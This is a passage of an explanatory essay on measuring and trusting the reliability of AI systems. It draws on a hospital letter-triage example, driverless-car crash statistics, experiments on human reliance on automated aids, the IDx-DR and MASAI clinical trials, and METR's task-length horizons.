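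Butler and Finelli found one exception, for a slow system that engineers can test much faster than they use it. This doesn't seem to cover the hospital's system, because somebody has to check whether each label is right. The system could probably label 30,000 old letters overnight, but checking them at 2 minutes a letter would take the clinician 1,000 hours.

### What driverless cars have shown

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to compare with such calculations.

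That is the minimum. If some deaths occurred, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate their rate to within 20%. If the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, it would need over 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matched human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't test-drive the cars enough before selling them to show that their death and injury rates were acceptable.

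Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the minimum distance needed to assess deaths. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 180 crashes instead of over 1,000. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

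The conclusion doesn't depend much on luck, even though three crashes is a small number. A fleet with a long-run average of nine such crashes over that distance might occasionally have only three, and nine would still be about 85% fewer than 58.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over those 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have had none about 5% of the time, and a fleet with half that rate about 23% of the time. A single death would raise the minimum test distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, so it isn't quite the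 right standard for city streets.

Some kinds of crash are also too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag went off, against 13 expected from human drivers, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found an advantage too. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers, reported 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers had. Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Chance could move a count of 64 by about a quarter either way, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to Axios'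 *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin the cars did slightly worse than human drivers, though on a small sample.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limitations of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in that period, and they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may be mainly due to automatic emergency braking. This objection matters to someone who would otherwise drive a new car carefully. But for a city that wants to know whether these taxis injure fewer people than its current traffic does, the average driver seems the right comparison, and the evidence on injuries is strong.

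A long record also contains old results. Someone who wanted to judge Waymo's cars as they are now might count only the roughly 50 million miles they drove between April and June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would on average have had about ten serious crashes, enough for a rough comparison, but only about half a death, which is too few to compare deaths.

### How long the window should be

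The hospital has the same difficulty with its 200 grades a month. Using more grades to estimate the system's present accuracy reduces sampling error but includes older results. If the hospital knows roughly how quickly accuracy changes, it can calculate the best number of grades to use.

Let $\delta$ be the change in accuracy from one graded output to the next. The average age of the last $n$ grades is about $n/2$ outputs, so their average accuracy differs from today's by about $\delta n/2$. The sampling margin is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s = 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The total error to allow for is then

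$$E(n) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\delta n}{2}$$

As $n$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{s}{2n^{3/2}} + \frac{\delta}{2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

With accuracy near 95%, $s$ is about 0.427. If accuracy falls by one percentage point a month and the clinician grades 200 letters a month, $\delta$ is 0.01/200, or 0.00005. The best window is then about 418 graded letters, or about two months of grading.

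| Window | Graded letters | Sampling margin | Error from old results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 6.0 points | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 month | 200 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 months | 400 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 800 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1,200 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

(Totals may differ from the sums because of rounding.)

Any window between one and four months gives a total error within half a point of the lowest possible, so the hospital needs only a rough idea of how fast accuracy is falling. If accuracy fell by a tenth of a point a month, the best window would be nearly ten months. At the original rate of decline, grading twice as many letters would shorten the best window from two months to about seven weeks and reduce the total error from 3.1 points to 2.5.

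The formula is cautious because it uses a 95% margin and assumes that both errors are in the same direction. If the hospital used one standard error instead of 1.96, the best window would be 267 letters, or about six weeks. The formula suits a hospital that knows roughly how fast accuracy is changing but not whether it is rising or falling. If the hospital knew that accuracy was falling by a point a month, it could use a longer window and correct for the fall.

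Usually, nobody knows the speed of the drift either. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a method that adjusts the window to the data and does almost as well as if the drift were known in advance. Roughly, it lengthens the window until the older results differ from the recent ones by more than chance would explain. For example, the hospital's latest 200 labels might be 91% right and the 200 before them 98%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the hospital should use only the latest 200. The method can't detect a change that began last week, because one week's results vary too much by chance.

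### A system that changes every 13 weeks

A supplier might replace the model inside the hospital's system every 13 weeks. In that time the clinician grades 650 letters. If all 650 labels are right, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.46%, which demonstrates a reliability of 99.5%. Those letters alone are too few to demonstrate 99.9%.

The hospital receives about 3,000 letters in 13 weeks. To get 2,995 graded outputs from one version, it would have to grade almost every letter and would finish just as the supplier installed the next version. The problem is worse when the right answer takes years to emerge, as it may in cancer screening.

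The hospital could keep the letters the clinician has graded and test each new version on them before putting it into use. A letter's correct label doesn't depend on which version classifies it, so the clinician wouldn't need to grade the letters again. After 60 weeks the hospital would have 3,000 letters and could test a new version on all of them in a day.

This is probably the best way to use the old grades, but it only shows how the new version handles old letters. If a new clinic had started to refer patients last month, hardly any of the 3,000 letters would come from it. The hospital would still need new grades, mainly to find out whether the new letters are different. The supplier must also not see the 3,000 letters, since it could adjust the system to get them right without improving it on others.

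### What earlier evidence can add

The hospital rarely starts with no idea how reliable a system is. It may know how the previous version performed, or how the same version is doing elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini include such knowledge through two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which describe what somebody believed before the test. The probability of running for a further time $t$ without failure becomes

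$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a$$

Here $b$ is added to $t_0$, so earlier evidence works like extra time without a failure. If the previous versions had got all 2,600 of their graded letters right over a year, the hospital could count part of that record towards the new version. But with 650 faultless letters of its own, the new version would need the equivalent of another 2,345 to demonstrate 99.9%. The hospital would have to count each old letter as 90% of a new one, which would require being nearly certain beforehand that the new version was as good as the old.

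Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about aircraft software. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million must essentially have believed that already. A developer's past successes don't justify such confidence either. If all $n$ of its earlier products met the requirement and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is

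$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the formula gives a one in twelve chance that the new product will fail. It also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Earlier evidence is more useful when the hospital wants a best estimate than when it wants a guarantee. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits meant to be conservative may backfire when used in further calculations. One system might have made no errors in 100 letters, and another 200 errors in 10,000. The 95% upper limit is 3% for the first and about 2.2% for the second, so a hospital that compared the limits would choose the second. But the first system's expected error rate, by the formula above, is only about 1%.

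*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If three stages of a process had each handled 300 letters without an error, adding their limits would give an error rate of 3%, even though the three stages are very unlikely to all be at their limits. The hospital should therefore use the limit to test whether a system meets a threshold, and the expected rate to compare average costs.

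### When the system grades itself

The hospital cannot solve the shortage of grades by asking the system to grade its own labels. It could collect 2,995 grades in minutes that way, but they would not show that the system is reliable, because they would come from the system being tested. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Roxanne, the driver in Vogel's example, made the same mistake when she judged her fuel gauge by its own readings. Stewart Cohen described a similar case in 2002, in which a father tests his colour vision by looking at slides. He sees a red one, believes it is red, and concludes that he got it right.

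The problem is awkward for reliabilists because each step seems to meet their standard. If the gauge is reliable, Roxanne's belief about the tank comes from a reliable process. So does her belief about what the gauge reads. She then deduces that the two agree and generalises from many such cases, which is normally a good way to reason. Cohen argued that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable.

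Philosophers disagree about which step to reject, but the result is worthless as a test. Evidence supports the claim that a system is reliable only if that evidence would be less likely from an unreliable system. A system that gives each letter the same label twice will agree with itself every time, whether it is right 99% of the time or 50%. A run of 2,995 agreements is certain in both cases, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it.

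Using a different AI model as the grader is better, to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Let $e$ be the system's true error rate, $h$ the share of its errors that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of correct labels that the grader wrongly rejects. The error rate that the grader reports is

$$e' = he + f(1-e), \quad \text{so} \quad e = \frac{e' - f}{h - f}$$

A system that agrees with itself every time has $h = f = 0$, so the second formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a grader that misses 90% of the errors, like the second copy in the last section, and never rejects a correct label will report an error rate of 0.5%. Grading more letters would make the hospital more confident in that figure without correcting it.

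If the hospital knew $h$ and $f$, it could correct for them, but it can only measure them on letters that the clinician has also graded. In ten weeks she will find about 25 errors. If the other model caught 20 of those, the hospital would estimate its catch rate at 80%, give or take about 16 points. An AI grader can help the hospital learn more from the clinician's 50 letters a week, but she still has to grade them. If the supplier changes either model, she will have to measure the catch rate again.

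## Experiments on people who use imperfect systems

By grading the labels, the hospital learns how often the system is right, but not what the nurse does with each label. Psychologists have long studied this by giving people an imperfect aid and comparing how well they do with and without it. Many of their experiments involve alarms or statistical forecasts, but two of the questions they study matter to the hospital: how accurate an aid must be before it helps, and how people respond when they see it make mistakes.

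### How inaccurate an aid can be before it does harm

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments on diagnostic automation, meaning systems that tell a person whether something is present, such as a fault or another aircraft, and leave the person to act. They estimated that people tend to do better with such a system than without it when its reliability is above about 70%, and worse when it is below that.

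Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, explain how Wickens and Dixon derived the 70% figure. The pair used only experiments in which people could see the raw information, some people worked without the aid, users knew the aid could be wrong, and the report gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. By Rein and colleagues' count, this left 16 studies with 35 comparisons. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2, in studies that tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

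These scores depend partly on how many people took part, because a large benefit in a small experiment may not be statistically significant. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, which they measured as

$$d = \frac{\text{average with the aid} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these had no proper comparison with people working unaided, and added three. The line they fitted was $d = 7.11R - 4.64$, where $R$ is the aid's reliability and $d$ is the effect size (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). It crosses zero at 65% reliability. When they resampled their 34 comparisons a million times and refitted the line each time, the 95% interval for the crossover ran from 39% to 72%.

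The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because several comparisons often came from the same study and the redrawing treated them as independent. All nine negative effects came from two studies by one research group, which used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have located a crossover at all. The individual results also vary a great deal:

| People and task | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid ($d$) |
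|---|---|---|
| Students flying an aircraft, all errors false alarms | 60% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
| Students flying an aircraft, all errors misses | 60% | −1.0 and +0.4 |
| Visual search | 67% | +2.9 and +3.2 |
| Certified air traffic controllers | 67% | +0.1 |
| Certified air traffic controllers | 75% | +0.5 |
| Pilots and students operating a drone | 80% | −0.3 and 0.0 |

An aid that was right 67% of the time helped people a great deal in one task, while one that was right 80% of the time didn't help at all in another. Part of the reason may be how accurate people are without the aid. If somebody accepts every output, the aid helps only if it is right more often than they are, so the crossover equals their own accuracy. A 70% aid would then help somebody who is right 60% of the time alone and hurt somebody who is right 95% of the time. The pooled figure therefore partly reflects how hard the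 tasks were.

An aid can make people perform worse even though they can ignore it, because it takes up attention and can lead them to abandon a correct judgment. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues had people identify types of vehicle with a system's help. A system that was right 90% of the time significantly reduced the time they took and the effort they reported, and one that was right 70% of the time still helped. These results are consistent with a crossover from help to harm at or below 70%, but they don't locate one.

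Reliability also depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues wanted to assess a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool's reliability was above their whole interval for the crossover if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the whole interval if they counted none of them. They concluded that a correct output should count only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information, since few controllers need to be told that two distant aircraft are safe. The hospital's system has the same ambiguity, since it is right on 95% of all letters but only 49% when the correct "routine" labels are left out.

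The 70% figure is therefore a rough warning that a poor aid can do harm. It is also a version of the comparative standard, since it compares a person's performance with and without the aid. An aid that is right 75% of the time might meet that standard, but a nurse who accepted all its labels would put 250 letters a month in the wrong pile.

### Stated and observed accuracy

A supplier usually states its system's accuracy before the hospital has seen the system work. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much a stated accuracy affects people's trust, and whether it still does after they have seen the system's results.

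In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online read information about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The model's answers were the same for everyone. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

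Yin and colleagues measured trust mainly by how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. During the first half, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more than the rest, while those told 70% switched about as often as those given no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before participants saw the results and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

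Participants who had read "90%" had little reason to give that figure so much less weight, even though they didn't know that it came from tests on 500 cases. The observed 80% came from only 20. If both sets of cases came from the same population, it is sensible to pool them, which gives 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%. A model that is right 90% of the time will also get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the poor result was unremarkable.

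A second experiment, with 757 people, gave some of them reason to doubt the model's stated accuracy. That figure was either 60% or 90%, and the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. The stated accuracy still affected how often people later followed the model if it had got all 20 right, but had no detectable effect if it had got only 11 right. This seems reasonable, since a model that was really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases.

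In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%. Its actual accuracy in the first half was 55%, 80% or 100%, and everyone saw the same answers in the second half. Its first-half accuracy affected how often people followed it, whichever figure was stated. The stated accuracy also had an effect, even when the model had been right only 55% of the time. Yin and colleagues may have been able to detect that effect this time because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment.

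Surprisingly, participants in the first experiment generally followed the model more after learning that it was 80% accurate, even if they had expected 95%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's performance with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model in the first half. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main results, and it did not hold for one group, which had expected 90% accuracy and saw 55%. It still gives people a reason to take an easy precaution that Yin and colleagues recommend, which is to try the task themselves before using the system. The nurse could sort 50 letters unaided and compare her results with the system's.

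### Giving up a system after seeing it err

Other experiments have found that seeing a system's results makes people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted past students' percentile rank in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

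The researchers divided participants into four groups. One made 15 predictions and saw how each turned out, another saw 15 of the model's predictions and their outcomes, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use only their own predictions or only the model's for ten more students, and earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so overrating themselves can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

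Somebody who expected a nearly perfect model and then saw 15 imperfect predictions should lose some confidence in it. But abandoning the model makes sense only if the alternative is better, and the people who had seen both had evidence that the alternative was worse.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, whose participants followed the model more after learning how it had done. The feedback may explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people every miss, one at a time, while Yin and colleagues gave only two totals, without showing which answers were wrong. Another difference is that participants in the speed-dating experiment could follow the model on one case and ignore it on the next. If the form of the feedback explains the conflict, a hospital manager who hears about errors one by one may be too quick to switch the system off. A monthly total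 for the system beside the nurse's own would then be a safer basis for that decision.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that others have often cited the 2015 work as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. In their own experiments, as Yin and colleagues summarise them, people gave more weight to a prediction about music or romance when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The effect was weaker when the alternative was their own prediction. People may therefore trust an algorithm at first and become averse to it only after seeing its mistakes.

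*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies, which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The hospital could apply this finding by letting the nurse change labels she disagrees with. She would then be more likely to keep using the system, but her changes could make the results better or worse.

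### Doing better than both the person and the system

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together make fewer errors than either would alone. According to Ferrario and colleagues, experiments show that teams of people and AI can do better than people working alone, and in some settings better than the AI alone. But they cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that complementarity is still hard to achieve in practice.

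Part of the difficulty is that the more accurate the system is, the better the nurse must be at spotting its errors to improve on it. There are only two labels, so when she overrules the system she either corrects an error or creates one. The team therefore beats the system only if more than half of her changes are right. If the system is right 95% of the time, its error rate on the letters she changes must be more than ten times its overall error rate. If it is right 80% of the time, the error rate on those letters need only be more than two and a half times the overall rate.

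People also make poor use of good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, sometimes with an aid that gave its own answer and its level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity, a measure of how well it told signals from noise, was 3, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy if the aid favours neither answer. With the aid, participants performed only slightly better than the least efficient ways of combining two judgments would predict, and they used its help much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

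Complementarity isn't always the right goal. Suppose the nurse moves 30 letters from the routine pile to the urgent one, and only one of them is urgent. She has corrected one error and created 29, so the team is now less accurate than the system. But by the hospital's figures she has saved 980 minutes on the urgent letter and lost a total of 580 on the others. Ferrario and colleagues note that the usual definition of complementarity counts only accuracy and ignores the size of the improvement and the effort it takes. A person and a system that are both poor judges can achieve complementarity and still perform poorly together.

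### When a better version gives worse results

Over months of working with a system, a user learns where it tends to fail. An update can make this knowledge out of date, and the user and the system together can then perform worse even though the system itself has improved.

Suppose the hospital's system labels 950 of 1,000 letters correctly each month. A hundred of the letters are handwritten, and 40 of the 50 errors are on those. The nurse has noticed this, so she rereads every handwritten letter and corrects any wrong labels. That leaves ten errors, so 99% of the letters end up with the right label.

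The supplier then installs a version that gets 970 letters right. It makes five errors on handwritten letters and 25 on the rest, all of them on letters that the old version labelled correctly. The nurse carries on as before and corrects the five:

| | System alone | System and nurse | Errors left after her check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| New version | 97% | 97.5% | 25 |

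The system now makes 40% fewer errors, but two and a half times as many get through as before. Telling the nurse that the new version reads handwriting well wouldn't be enough, because 30 errors would get through if she stopped rereading altogether. She needs to know where the new errors are, and the clinician's weekly sample would contain only about one of them.

An update is compatible with the old version to the extent that it gets the same cases right. One measure is

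$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Here the compatibility is 925/950, or 97.4%. If the new version had corrected 20 of the old errors on handwritten letters and made no new ones, its accuracy would still be 97%, but its compatibility would be 100% and the nurse's habit would still work. The hospital can measure compatibility before installing an update by running both versions on letters kept from earlier grading. It should also read the letters that only the old version got right, because they may have something in common that the hospital can warn the nurse about.

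This is one invented case, and a different pattern of errors would have given a different result. It is harder to say how often real updates do this. According to Ferrario and colleagues, it is poorly understood how stable complementarity remains as systems change and people learn.

### Whether trust follows the first impression or the record

The experiments by Yin and colleagues show that first impressions matter and that experience weakens them. Each participant received only one report, after 20 cases, so the experiments can't show whether people attend to the whole record or only the recent part. To test this, an experiment would have to give two groups the same results in a different order. For example, one group could see a bad month followed by eleven good ones, and the other could see the good months first. If people judged by the whole record, both groups would end with the same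 trust.

Yu and colleagues, whose work Yin and colleagues describe, tracked people's trust more closely. Participants used a system that looked for faulty items on a simulated production line, and learned its accuracy only from feedback. Their trust settled at a level that corresponded to the system's accuracy, but the system's failures affected their trust more than its successes did.

A simple rule would produce both findings. Suppose that after each correct output a person's trust, measured from 0 to 1, moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards 1, and that after each wrong output it moves a fraction $c$ of the way towards 0. If the system is right with probability $p$, average trust settles at

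$$T = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)c}$$

If $a$ and $c$ are equal, trust settles at the system's true accuracy. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a system that is right 95% of the time settles at only 86%.

Under this rule, recent results count most and the first impression fades. With invented values of 2% for $a$ and 6% for $c$, about 41% of the first impression would remain after 40 outputs with feedback, and about 1% after 200, which is a month of the clinician's grades. A first impression could therefore last through a whole laboratory session but hardly matter to somebody who had used the system for two months.

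In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang found that people's use of an imperfect aid changed even within one experiment. Their 41 participants had to keep a moving target on course while the aid helped them detect threats. Over the four quarters of the experiment, they increasingly acted on the aid's alarms and took no action when it was silent, and their scores rose. If the experiment had stopped after the first quarter, its results would have understated both how much participants depended on the aid and how well they did with it.

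### From an hour in the laboratory to months of work

Short experiments are good at isolating causes. In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues showed everyone the same answers from the model, and randomly assigned which stated accuracy each person read and who could earn a bonus. This let them separate the effect of the stated accuracy from the effects of the bonus and of differences between models. A hospital could rarely separate these effects using its own records, because changing supplier changes the stated accuracy, the system and the letters it gets wrong all at once.

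But the systems in these experiments make errors far more often than the hospital's does. In the speed-dating experiment, the model got about one answer in five wrong. In 40 letters, the hospital's system would make two errors on average, and the chance that it missed an urgent letter would be only about one in ten. A session of that length is too short to study how people respond to such rare misses. In the first admissions study, the participants who saw the model's predictions also learned each student's actual result immediately, whereas the nurse may never find out that a "routine" label was wrong.

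The people and the stakes differ too. The laboratory participants in the admissions studies were in their early twenties on average, and the whole task took 20 minutes. Yin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for experts or for life-and-death decisions. They call for research on much longer use, including how long people take to notice that a system is less accurate than they were led to expect. Over months, users may also lose skill at a task that a system does for them.

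The hospital could run a longer experiment itself. It could show a random half of its nurses the system's accuracy over the last two months and the other half its accuracy over the whole year. After an update made the system worse, the hospital could compare how soon the two groups began to reread the labels.

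## Trials and benchmarks with a fixed pass mark

A hospital that chose its pass mark after seeing the grades could always choose one that its system met. People who run clinical trials guard against this by writing down beforehand the pass mark, which cases will count, and when counting will stop. Researchers who test general-purpose AI systems more often publish a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and leave readers to decide what counts as a pass.

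### Two pass marks for an eye test

The AI system IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor's review, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017 (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Partly because of their results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

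The trial had one pass mark for people with the disease and another for people without it. The system had to detect more than 85% of the first group, a share that doctors call sensitivity, and to clear more than 82.5% of the second, which they call specificity. (These are $s$ and $r$ in the formula for the hospital's labels.)

Abràmoff and colleagues say that the marks reflected the regulator's requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. They compare the two kinds of error, but don't derive the marks from the consequences of errors. Sensitivity is the safety criterion, because a patient the system misses may not get treatment, while a false alarm only sends somebody to an eye specialist, who would see that nothing needed treating. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, so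 85% was demanding compared with ordinary practice.

Each pass mark also had a lower figure that the trial had to rule out statistically, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The researchers calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it to have at least an 85% chance of ruling out each lower figure. They enrolled 900 people and could fully analyse 819, of whom 198 had the disease.

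| | Pass mark | Figure to rule out | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system passed, but the trial didn't show that its true sensitivity is above 85%, because the interval reaches down to about 82%. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease, and would have had to detect about 179 to put the whole interval above 85%. The trial therefore doesn't support reading "exceeded 85%" as a guaranteed minimum for sensitivity, though that reading would be correct for specificity.

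IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, so it needed safeguards against the company's influence. A contractor locked the software before the first patient took part and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results early, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded a second, better set of photographs without seeing the system's answers.

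Missing results could still have made the system look more accurate than it was. Forty people had no grading from the reading centre, and the system rejected the photographs of another 33 as too poor to use. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75% but was below the pass mark. Ten of the 33 people with rejected photographs had the disease. Counting them as misses would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%, although that is too harsh if the practice refers everyone whose photographs are rejected.

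An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the trial system to do worse in the clinics, because staff took the photographs after four hours of training and the reading centre's wider images showed disease that the system's photographs didn't cover. The system couldn't have met a pass mark based on the laboratory figure in clinical use.

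The trial's figures also need adjusting for how common the disease is among a doctor's own patients. Of the system's 238 positive results, 173 (73%) were right, but the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients to find enough people with the disease. In a practice where only 10% of patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 51% of positive results and 98.5% of negative results were right.

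### Waiting for the missed cancers

The IDx-DR trial could finish in seven months because every patient had the second set of photographs soon after the first. In breast screening, nobody knows at the time which cancers the radiologists have missed. Many of these, called interval cancers, are found only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in a Swedish screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, one radiologist read the rest, and the program also supported their decisions. The trial therefore tested the whole process, including the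 rule for how many radiologists read each examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.1. The difference just missed statistical significance. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that a later analysis found rates of 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading for the radiologists with AI.

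Finding more cancers isn't enough for a pass, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A program could find many of these and still miss the dangerous ones. The expert panel thinks this is unlikely here, since most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, is a more direct test, but it required two years of follow-up. Enrolling more women would have made the estimate more precise but wouldn't have shortened the follow-up.

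MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that its purpose was to show that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of interval cancers in two groups of equal size, with and without AI, the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio between them is about

$$\frac{a}{b}\,\exp\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}\right)$$

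The new method passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers, new method to old, is below the margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 50,000 women, the old method leaves 100 interval cancers, and the margin is a 20% increase, or a ratio of 1.2. If the new method also leaves 100, the upper end is 1.32 and it fails, even though the two did equally well. If it leaves 88, the upper end is 1.17 and it passes. But the lower end is 0.66, so the interval includes 1 and the trial hasn't shown that the new method is better.

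According to the expert panel, women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Sensitivity was significantly higher, by 6.7%, and specificity was 98.5%. These results are good evidence that the AI-supported method isn't much worse at preventing interval cancers, but they don't show that it prevents more of them.

A hospital that judged its referral labels by what happened to patients would also have to wait. If the harm from a missed urgent letter took six months to appear, the hospital could not judge January's labels until July. A supplier that replaced the model every 13 weeks would have replaced it twice by then. The clinician's grades are available within days, but they are a substitute for the outcome, just as the number of cancers found was in MASAI.

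### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

An eye test or a mammogram reader does one job, so one pair of pass marks can cover it. General-purpose systems attempt tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to days, and their chance of success depends heavily on that time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, fixes a success rate and estimates how long a task can be before the system falls below that rate.

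METR gives each system a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it, which may be much longer than the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The system usually attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the curve has the form

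$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, $(t/h)^\beta$ must equal one quarter, which gives

$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

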